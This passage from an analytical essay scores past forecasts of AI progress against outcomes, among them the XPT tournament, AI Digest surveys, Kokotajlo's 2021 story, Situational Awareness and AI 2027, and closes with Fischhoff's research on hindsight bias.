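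This result pools AI experts with experts on other subjects, some of whom did worse than the superforecasters. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

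Specialists expected faster progress than generalists did in both climate technology and AI. Their forecasts were more accurate than the generalists' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. If specialists tend to be optimistic about the technology they study, some of the AI experts' lead came from working in a field where optimism happened to be right. Two fields are too few to establish that tendency, but the possibility is another reason to doubt that the 65 to 1 figure measures insight.

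Typical participants in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen, such as the use of a weapon, or about quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have worked terribly for MATH scores. Still, a forecaster who can't beat the trend rule over a mixed set of questions has shown little general foresight. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

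### Accuracy and beliefs about danger

FRI had hoped to use the short-range results to judge whose long-range forecasts were more believable. It compared each participant's short-range accuracy with their estimates of the chance of various disasters by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. People who worried a lot about AI forecast the next few years about as accurately as people who didn't.

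The two camps mostly hadn't disagreed about the next few years. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the published paper on the tournament, that strong believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. The participants most and least concerned about AI showed surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-range indicators. When two groups give nearly the same forecasts, the outcomes can't show that one group is better at forecasting.

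Timing doesn't explain much of the disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts about danger either. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) report that Alexander quotes, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. When FRI asked the superforecasters to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070, the figure rose only to 1%, still below the 3% that AI experts gave with no such assumption. Most of the gap therefore came from different expectations of what AGI would do. In a later project, FRI brought together 22 people from two groups with extreme views, which put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and 0.12% respectively. They looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most.

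One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested that the best forecasters may be more worried than these results imply. Alexander had named a few top performers in his yearly contest, including Samotsvety, a team of prize-winning forecasters, and Metaculus's combined forecast. The reader noticed that they gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but warned that the sample was tiny and came from a small social circle, and that this was a pattern the reader would have liked to find.

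### Who the experts were

Whether the AI risk community deserves credit for the experts' better forecasts depends on who the experts were. About 42% of all the experts (roughly 37 people) said they had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters (roughly 7). Going to a meetup is a weak sign of belonging to the community, and the 42% includes people who study nuclear war and pandemics. Still, the high attendance makes the experts a poor sample of mainstream AI researchers, few of whom go to such meetups.

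Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, wrote a LessWrong post about it that Alexander quotes at length. McCluskey didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. As far as he could tell, FRI had chosen its experts for their respectable publications on catastrophic risks, and he thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he met. Many of the other superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was another round of hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Because he was used to LessWrong, he had mostly forgotten that smart people still held that view.

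McCluskey's case shows that the tournament's labels are a poor fit for the question of who foresaw AI progress. He belonged to the AI risk community and was more worried about AI than most of his fellow superforecasters, yet his forecasts count toward the superforecasters' results. The tournament mainly compared specialists who had fairly strong ties to effective altruism with generalist forecasters who had weak ones. The specialists did better on AI, which is mild evidence in the community's favor. Hardly any ordinary machine learning researchers seem to have taken part, so the tournament provides almost no evidence about how well they forecast.

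The AI experts were also few. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the numbers for some of the long-range questions. Nine AI experts forecast the date of the first "advanced AI", a system that can pass a two-hour Turing test against a determined judge and meet three other requirements. Their median was 2046, and that of the 30 or so superforecasters who answered was 2060. Only five AI experts estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists. They put it at 9%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%. Half of the experts across all fields dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

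Like the researchers in Grace's surveys, the superforecasters seem to have had no settled view of the long run. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a median 13% chance of AGI by 2070, but about 38% of them agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years. They also gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but a 3% chance that it would before 2100. The second probability should be at least as high as the first, because every year before 2070 is also before 2100. Their skill at short-range geopolitical questions evidently didn't carry over to these long-range ones.

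### Yudkowsky and Christiano on the Olympiad

Yudkowsky seldom gives numerical forecasts, but he gave one for the Mathematical Olympiad. In late 2021 he and Paul Christiano looked for a question on which their opposing views of takeoff led to different predictions. They settled on whether an AI would be able to win Olympiad gold by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16% and Christiano gave it 8%.

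In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold. Yudkowsky's Brier score is 0.71 at worst, and Christiano's is 0.85. Yudkowsky gave this outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano did, and about seven times the probability given by the tournament's superforecasters, who answered months later and could take Minerva's result into account. The tournament's AI experts gave nearly the same probability as Christiano.

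This is a success for Yudkowsky, and it is easier to check than most of the successes people credit him with. But it is only one question, about an event he thought would probably not happen. It also supports his probability estimate more than his theory of sudden jumps, because a DeepMind system had already reached silver level at the 2024 Olympiad, so the gold medal continued fast but fairly continuous progress. Both men belonged to the AI risk community, so crediting the community with Yudkowsky's forecast means counting Christiano's too.

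### The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress over the following year. Epoch AI analysed the answers of the 421 participants, most of whom had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. About three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Most participants were worried about AI this time, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

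| Question | When the survey opened, or soon after | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing problems in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
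| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, except the one for Cybench. All five scores rose a lot in one year, and the median forecaster expected most of the rise. But the most accurate forecast, for FrontierMath, was partly lucky. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its model o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before the announcement gave a median about 30% below the eventual score, and those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high. These errors roughly cancelled out when Epoch AI combined the two groups.

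Forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The starting figure was partly out of date because it included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The three companies' true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting point, but it grew 4.8-fold. Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. The answer fell within 58% of these ranges for revenue, compared with 87% for SWE-bench Verified.

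They made the opposite mistake about the public. Some expected job losses and safety fears to make AI a major national concern, but few Americans considered it one in 2025. These forecasters may have overestimated public concern because they spend so much time thinking about AI risk themselves.

The survey also asked about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for a model's ability to act on its own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. All three rose. The Brier score for these answers is about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Although the respondents were worried about AI, they underestimated the risk from biological weapons, and many had doubted that a model could meaningfully help people with only basic training.

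Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than the others but were about as accurate. They averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions and the others averaged +0.059, on a scale where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups did not really differ, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 39% of the time. One reason for the similar scores is that people can expect HLMI late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades partly because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to what AI can do in the economy.

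Some well-known members of the AI risk community did very well. Ajeya Cotra came third and Peter Wildeford 14th with their forecasts for 2025, which Matthews cites as a reason for his new trust. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of the project's staff, who forecast AI for a living, placed 10th (Jonas Vollmer), 16th (Thomas Larsen) and 41st (Daniel Kokotajlo) of the 413 people it counts. These three did worst on questions where they had expected too much progress. The project named only staff who agreed to it, and their colleague Eli Lifland, who chose the scoring method and decided how the questions resolved, kept his own place private.

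These rankings compare members of a mostly worried group with one another. They can't show whether the group forecasts better than the mainstream, because AI Digest didn't have several hundred ordinary conference authors answer the same questions in the same weeks. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) allows a small comparison on one question. The median of its 15 forecasters was 65.7%, about 25 points too high. Fifteen volunteers are too few to represent any larger group, but their answer shows that expecting more progress didn't always mean being more accurate.

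The survey's respondents predicted only about half the actual revenue, even though Epoch AI suspects they expected faster near-term progress than almost anyone else in the world. If Epoch is right, a mainstream group would probably have been even further off on revenue and closer on public concern. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody surveyed such a group.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

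FRI also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which draws on a broader set of experts. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts replied: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. FRI put the same questions to 58 superforecasters and about a thousand members of the public. Few of LEAP's questions have resolved, but in the early results, experts underestimated AI progress.

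In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total, while GPT-5.2 solved five. The advance was smaller than the percentages suggest, but it still came five years earlier than the median expert expected.

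Progress in mathematics may have surprised the panel more. In August and September 2025, FRI asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave about 60% by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about a year after the survey. Assuming an equal chance each year, the 60% forecast implied only about a 6% chance in the first year.

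Panel members have since raised their average estimates of AI's importance, the superforecasters by more than the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked them in mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (FRI, 2026) compares the answers of people who replied both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly where the experts had started. This fits the XPT results, in which the superforecasters were the more surprised of the two groups, though both could still be wrong about 2040.

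The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gave its LEAP experts descriptions of three possible speeds of AI progress by 2030 and asked them to predict what share of the panel would later choose each one. The experts predicted 23% for "rapid" progress, which FRI at first reported as the chance that it would happen. Someone who is certain that progress will fall just short of "rapid" might still expect 23% of the panel to call it that. FRI reworded its report to match the question after readers objected, according to the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

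### First results for 2026

AI Digest's survey for 2026 closed in January, and its questions run until the end of the year. But Cotra has already scored some of her own forecasts in *Hurtling through 2026*, published on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, in August 2026. In January she had described five pairs of tasks that AI might do during the year. She gave the easier task in each pair about an 80% chance and the harder one about 20%.

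By 13 August AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks. Anthropic's models had finished two Pokémon games, and several AI systems had scored 42 out of 42 at the 2026 Olympiad, solving the kind of final problem they had failed to solve a year earlier. AI had probably also done a third, making a simple story game from a one-paragraph request. Among the harder tasks, Cotra thought AI had met the one about publishing in a top mathematics journal "in spirit", since it had settled more than a dozen open questions, though people doubted that it could write the papers unaided. AI was nowhere near organizing a wedding for 100 guests, and she wasn't sure that it could manage a child's birthday party.

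If her probabilities were right, about five of the ten should happen by the end of December (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). Three or four had happened with more than four months to go, so she seems to have been somewhat too cautious. She estimates that the milestones came 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. In January, several people whose views she respects had told her the same forecasts were probably too bold. But she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and she notes that such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

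## Three scenario forecasts compared with events

Cotra's ten tasks are separate questions, so she can score them one at a time. Other people in or near the AI risk community have written connected forecasts covering several years. Daniel Kokotajlo published one in 2021. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay with dated forecasts of AI's abilities, costs and politics. Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. All three forecasts did fairly well on technology and money and worse on politics, though their overall accuracy depends a lot on how a reader scores them.

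### Kokotajlo's story from 2021

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021) while he was at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group with roots in effective altruism. He described how he thought 2022 would go, then assumed that had happened and described 2023, and so on to 2026. He expected real events to diverge from the story quickly. He asked anyone who later criticized him for this to show a story they had written in 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate.

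| Year | What Kokotajlo described | What happened | Verdict on the dated statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI revenue repays training costs within about a year | OpenAI was earning about $2 billion a year by the end of 2023, far more than GPT-4 cost to train | Right |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | The US imposed its main controls in October 2022 | Wrong year |
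| 2024 | The chip shortage eases as new factories open | The shortage got worse | Wrong |
| 2024 | Campaigns make heavy use of AI persuasion before "Harris' election" | Harris lost, and AI propaganda had less effect than people feared | Wrong |
| 2025 | AI matches experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, and the same training produces useful agents | Meta's program Cicero played Diplomacy well in 2022, and agents came from other kinds of training | Wrong |
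| 2025 | Developers concentrate on letting models work longer before they answer, not on making them bigger | Developers began doing this in late 2024 | Right |
| 2026 | AI assistants do serious paid work, but the world economy grows no faster | Both are true so far | Right |
| 2026 | The internet splits into territories with their own censorship and propaganda | It hasn't | Wrong |

Spicer's *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (February 2025) graded 35 statements Kokotajlo had made about 2022 to 2024. Spicer found 19 right, 9 partly right or ambiguous and 7 wrong. (His printed totals for the last two are 8 and 6, but his yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.) Accuracy fell for later years, from 7 right out of 9 for 2022 to 7 out of 16 for 2024. Spicer thought the technical statements did better than the social ones, and that Kokotajlo had underestimated AI's abilities. He spent about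 an hour on the grading. It wasn't fully independent, because he changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo.

Kokotajlo graded his own forecast in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Collier (2026). He takes credit for foreseeing that text predictors would become chatbots, then systems that reason in text before answering, then agents. He says he was lucky to get the years nearly right. He had expected developers to get agents by training language models on games. He now calls this "totally wrong", because they used programming, mathematics and web research instead. Models did also learn to play games, including the two Pokémon games from Cotra's scoring in Planned Obsolescence.

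On propaganda, Kokotajlo at first says he "basically missed this". Later in the interview he says the effect might be as large as he predicted without anybody noticing. That could be true, but nobody can score a prediction if the predicted effect could have happened unnoticed.

Spicer and Collier also disagree about Kokotajlo's prediction that developers would not train anything substantially bigger in 2024, and that the largest run would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Spicer counts this among the most impressive predictions in the essay, while Collier counts the part about bigger models as a miss because companies did train some. The compute estimate was close to the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train xAI's Grok-2. Spicer had first compared the estimate with a DeepSeek model trained on about a fourteenth as much compute, until a reader pointed out that Grok-2 was a better comparison.

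### The same story scored by theme

In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Scott Alexander writes of the 2021 essay's author, "He got it all right." He then qualifies this, noting that the essay got the dates wrong for the chip controls and Diplomacy and predicted propaganda that never arrived. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, but many readers with nothing to gain have had the same first reaction.

Counting by dated statement, Kokotajlo got three of the eight in the table right. But someone could also reduce the essay to five themes:

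- text predictors turn into useful assistants
- AI companies earn a lot of money
- the US and China fight over chips
- the economy as a whole carries on as before
- AI propaganda and censorship take over public debate

Scoring by theme raises Kokotajlo's score from 38% to 80%, or four out of five, because a forecast can count as right even if the year or mechanism was wrong. The score also depends on the choice and weighting of themes. Propaganda and censorship take up more than half of what he wrote about 2024, so weighting the themes by length would give him a much lower score.

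Neither count is obviously correct. Suppose a story has twenty independent steps, each 80% likely. Its author should expect to get about sixteen right, but the chance that all twenty happen is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Even a good forecaster's detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, so a few wrong details are weak evidence against the forecaster. But the story also comes without probabilities, so readers can't tell which steps its author was sure of and which he made up to keep the story moving, and Kokotajlo says he made up quite a lot.

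Kokotajlo's challenge to his critics was fair, because a forecast's score means more when it can be compared with another's. The best comparison would have been an equally detailed story written by a mainstream researcher in 2021. Without one, the essay is good evidence that Kokotajlo understood where language models were heading, but weaker evidence of how far ahead of other people he was.

### Aschenbrenner and the spending figures

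Aschenbrenner had worked on safety at OpenAI and had earlier ties to effective altruism. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". People often shorten this to a prediction that AGI will arrive by then. He also made forecasts that are easier to check.

| Forecast in June 2024 | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models will soon master GPQA, a test of very hard science questions on which the best score was about 60% | Right. OpenAI reported 87.7% for its model o3 that December |
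| The world will invest about $500 billion in AI in 2026 | Close, and probably too low |
| A big technology company could be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026 | Probably late. OpenAI and Anthropic reached that level together in July |
| Open-source models will fall behind | Wrong so far |
| Key American AI secrets will leak to China by mid-2026 | Outsiders can't check |
| AI will be able to work like a remote employee by 2027 | Open |
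| The US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Too early to say |

An outside grader reached a similar result in *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), rating three of eight major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong one was about open-source models, and the grader thinks it damages the essay's argument about geopolitics more than people realize. Aschenbrenner wanted American companies to guard their secrets so that the country would keep its lead, but secrecy protects that lead less if anybody can download a model only months behind.

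Matthews is more favourable, and cites another retrospective to say that most of Aschenbrenner's predictions turned out right. His example is AI infrastructure investment for 2026, which he says was projected at $520 billion and is on track to reach $650 to $700 billion. Aschenbrenner's own table puts the projection at about $500 billion. The $650 to $700 billion estimate is consistent with what the largest companies announced early in the year. Amazon planned about $200 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet $175 to $185 billion and Meta $115 to $135 billion. Microsoft had just spent $37.5 billion in one quarter, a rate of $150 billion a year. The total for the four companies is $640 to $670 billion.

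The two figures measure slightly different things. Aschenbrenner forecast worldwide AI investment, while the other total covers only four companies and includes non-AI spending such as Amazon's warehouses. These differences affect the comparison in opposite ways, and the forecast was good even if both are large. It is evidence that Aschenbrenner understood how much companies would be willing to spend. His prediction about whether that spending will produce AGI by the end of 2027 can't be judged yet.

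### *AI 2027* and its most likely year

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it automates programming, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Many readers took the title as the date the authors expected. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

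The most likely year for AGI can easily differ from the median year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50%. If AGI doesn't arrive in 2027, that barely counts against the forecast, but a scenario set in that year will look badly wrong.

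The outcomes below come mainly from the authors' own grading, and the revenue figure for 2026 from Todd.

| Statement in the scenario | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, reaches 85% | Mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Companies sell agents as personal assistants, but few people use them | Mid-2025 | Right |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI got there by October |
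| The leading company earns $18 billion a year | Late 2025 | OpenAI earned about $20 billion |
| The leader is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | Late 2025 | Zero to two months |
| China brings its AI projects together under the state | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
| The leading company earns $38 billion a year | September 2026 | Anthropic earned about $65 billion |
| AI has begun to take some jobs | Late 2026 | No large effect on total employment |

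The revenue figures are yearly rates. On revenue, a scenario that many people found absurdly fast was too slow.

### The authors' own grades

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) measured the pace of real events relative to the scenario. If something takes twenty months and the scenario allowed ten, the pace is 50%. The overall figure in February was about 65%. The scenario's final stretch, from fully automated programming to superintelligence, runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those numbers by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, which moves the stretch from 2027 to a period between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing and staff to slow, so they added roughly another year.

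The 65% came from grouping the predictions into categories and averaging the categories. Averaging the fifteen individual predictions gave 75%, and taking their median gave 84%. The AI Futures Project, which the authors run, preferred 65% even though it was less favorable to them. It had a good reason, since seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which it considers less important than what models can do.

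In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Revenue had grown quickly, but the update also changed the method, dropping some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where progress had been "surprisingly slow". Some of the increase may therefore come from leaving out those scores.

The largest error in *AI 2027* was about public concern over AI, which did not increase in the survey its authors had chosen to track it. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one of the authors suggested that perhaps they should have left this category out, since AI doesn't improve faster when people pay attention to it. A reader agreed that it was irrelevant to timelines but wanted it graded separately. The reader also trusted the survey more than the authors' impression that people now talk about AI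 much more, because the authors mostly hear from people interested in it. The reader seems right. Forecasters can reasonably ignore public opinion when predicting technology, but *AI 2027* also forecast politics, and leaving out its worst category would make that forecast look better than it was.

The August update lists other misses, including one on security. The authors had expected OpenBrain to be secure against professional criminal hackers by mid-2026, but they don't think OpenAI or Anthropic deserves that rating. Their forecast that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind was about right.

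Todd, who is not part of the project, calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. But he takes the 70% to 90% figure from the authors, so his independent evidence is mostly the revenue comparison. He also already had a view on the subject, having argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility.

### Later, then earlier again

When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028. By November 2025 it was about 2030, and Lifland's had moved from 2033 in July to 2035. Both men then moved their forecasts earlier. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

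The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, a condition they made explicit in August after finding that they had applied it inconsistently. The condition makes the forecasts clearer, but nobody will be able to score the forecasts if governments or companies do slow AI down.

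The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%.

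In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the METR report in much the same way and stresses that METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. RSI is recursive self-improvement, the process Yudkowsky had in mind in 2008. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

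Earlier estimates of how much AI helps its own developers were just as unsettled. An early METR experiment found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI doubled their programming speed, and in April 2026 they raised the estimate to four times. *AI 2027*'s own scoring put this part of the scenario at only 17% of the expected pace in February and ahead of schedule nine months later. Some of that change is real progress, but a measure that can move so far in nine months doesn't settle whether the scenario is on track.

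### Time horizons

METR also publishes the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that horizons doubled about every four months in METR's original results. A November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

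This progress is very fast, but slower than *AI 2027* requires. In February its authors said that, at the scenario's speed, models should be able to complete programming tasks of about three working weeks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Todd reported in October that models had passed three hours at that reliability in April, and that his own forecast of six hours by the end of the year seemed on track. Three working weeks is 120 hours, twenty times his forecast. If horizons keep doubling every four months, models would get from six hours to 120 in about seventeen months.

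The world is five months ahead of the scenario on one of its authors' chosen measures and more than a year behind on another. The time horizon is the more direct measurement, but it has become much less precise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, explains that METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long a person would take to do them. METR's estimate for one Claude model in early 2026 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra also writes that in January she expected the best horizon to be about 24 hours at the end of the year, but by March she already thought this forecast was much too conservative.

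### Work that nobody can check automatically

Developers can train a model on programming or mathematics by having a computer check the answers. This is harder to do for choosing a research question or judging an argument. Newsroom America describes two of METR's tests of such work. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

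Newsroom America also reports that Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. But he thinks researchers need to do much more work to understand the problem fully. The main uncertainty is how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks.

A gap between the two kinds of task would help explain why benchmark scores and revenue have risen enormously without a large effect on employment so far. It also matters a great deal for *AI 2027*, because the scenario depends on AI becoming good at deciding which experiments are worth running, as well as coding them. In August the AI Futures Project cited early results in which a Claude model matched human experts at this judgement, but those tests used questions with checkable answers.

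## What the cases share, and how selective recall changes the score

*AI 2027* gave dates and numbers, so its team could grade the forecast. Most earlier forecasters wrote less that could be graded, and few had a rival who answered the same questions.

| Forecaster | Date | Right | Wrong | Compared with | Scorable when made? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1978 to 1998 | Price of computing | How machines would become intelligent | AI researchers who expected centuries | Hardware only |
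| Kurzweil | 1999 | 2029 for human-level AI looks good | Hardware and daily life in 2019 | Nobody | Partly |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 to 2001 | AI would matter | Nanotechnology by 2010, AI soon after 2005 | Nobody | Mostly |
| Yudkowsky and Hanson | 2008 | Yudkowsky on hand-entered knowledge, Hanson on hardware | Yudkowsky on hardware, Hanson on hand-entered knowledge | Each other | Mostly not |
| Legg | 2009 | AGI around 2025, by some definitions | Which learning methods | People at an AGI conference | Yes, once "AGI" is defined |
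| Bostrom and MIRI | 2014 to 2017 | Machines can understand a wish and not follow it | Language would come late | Christiano and Drexler | Mostly not |
| Surveyed AI researchers | 2016 | Number of milestones by 2023 | Mathematics, by decades | Nobody at the time | Yes |
| Ng, Etzioni, LeCun and Marcus | 2015 to 2022 | Robots and driverless cars are hard | Limits of language models | Nobody | Mostly not |
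| Amodei | 2017 or 2018 | Scaling would work | AI would pass quickly through the human range | Doubtful colleagues | No, unpublished |
| Cotra | 2020 | Spending and price of computing | Progress in algorithms | Yudkowsky and surveyed researchers | Yes |
| Kokotajlo | 2021 | Chatbots, then reasoning, then agents | Propaganda | Nobody | Dates but no probabilities |
| AI experts and superforecasters | 2022 | Experts were less surprised by AI | Both expected too little in mathematics | Each other | Yes |
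| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | Spending in 2026 | Open models would fall behind | Nobody | Partly |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | Revenue would grow very fast | Public concern | Nobody | Partly |

Forecasters who extended a measured trend usually predicted the trend well but were worse at predicting what it would lead to. Few people in any group expected machines to write good essays before they could fold laundry. The cases differ most in how much anyone can check. Moravec, Amodei and Kokotajlo made three of the most admired forecasts without giving probabilities, so judging them depends heavily on people's memories, including the forecasters' own.

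### Remembering what one expected

*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (2003, reprinted from 1975), describes three experiments on how knowing an outcome changes people's judgement of how likely it was. In the first, more than 350 students in Israel read short accounts of real events they were unlikely to know about, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students were not told how the event ended. Four other groups each read a different ending presented as true, so three of the four read a false one. All the students then estimated the probability of each ending from the facts in the account.

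| Ending | Students told no ending | Students told this ending was true |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, and the reported ending seemed more likely in every one, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The ending also affected which facts the students thought relevant. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who thought the British had won gave 5.78 to the statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", and those who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11. Similarly, someone who has used a chatbot sees the speech and translation experiments of the 2000s and 2010s as obvious signs of what was coming.

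In the second experiment, 80 students read an ending and had to answer as if they didn't know it. They still rated it 9.2 points more likely than students who hadn't been told it. In the third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who hadn't been told the ending. Those who knew an ending overestimated, by an average of 8.7 points, how likely the others had thought it.

Fischhoff also describes a study closer to the problem with AI forecasts. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people gave probabilities for events such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that hadn't. Many events they had called nearly impossible then occurred, but they remembered almost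 none of these mistakes.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two failed attempts and one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 experiments. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 people. The exact size of the effect is therefore uncertain.

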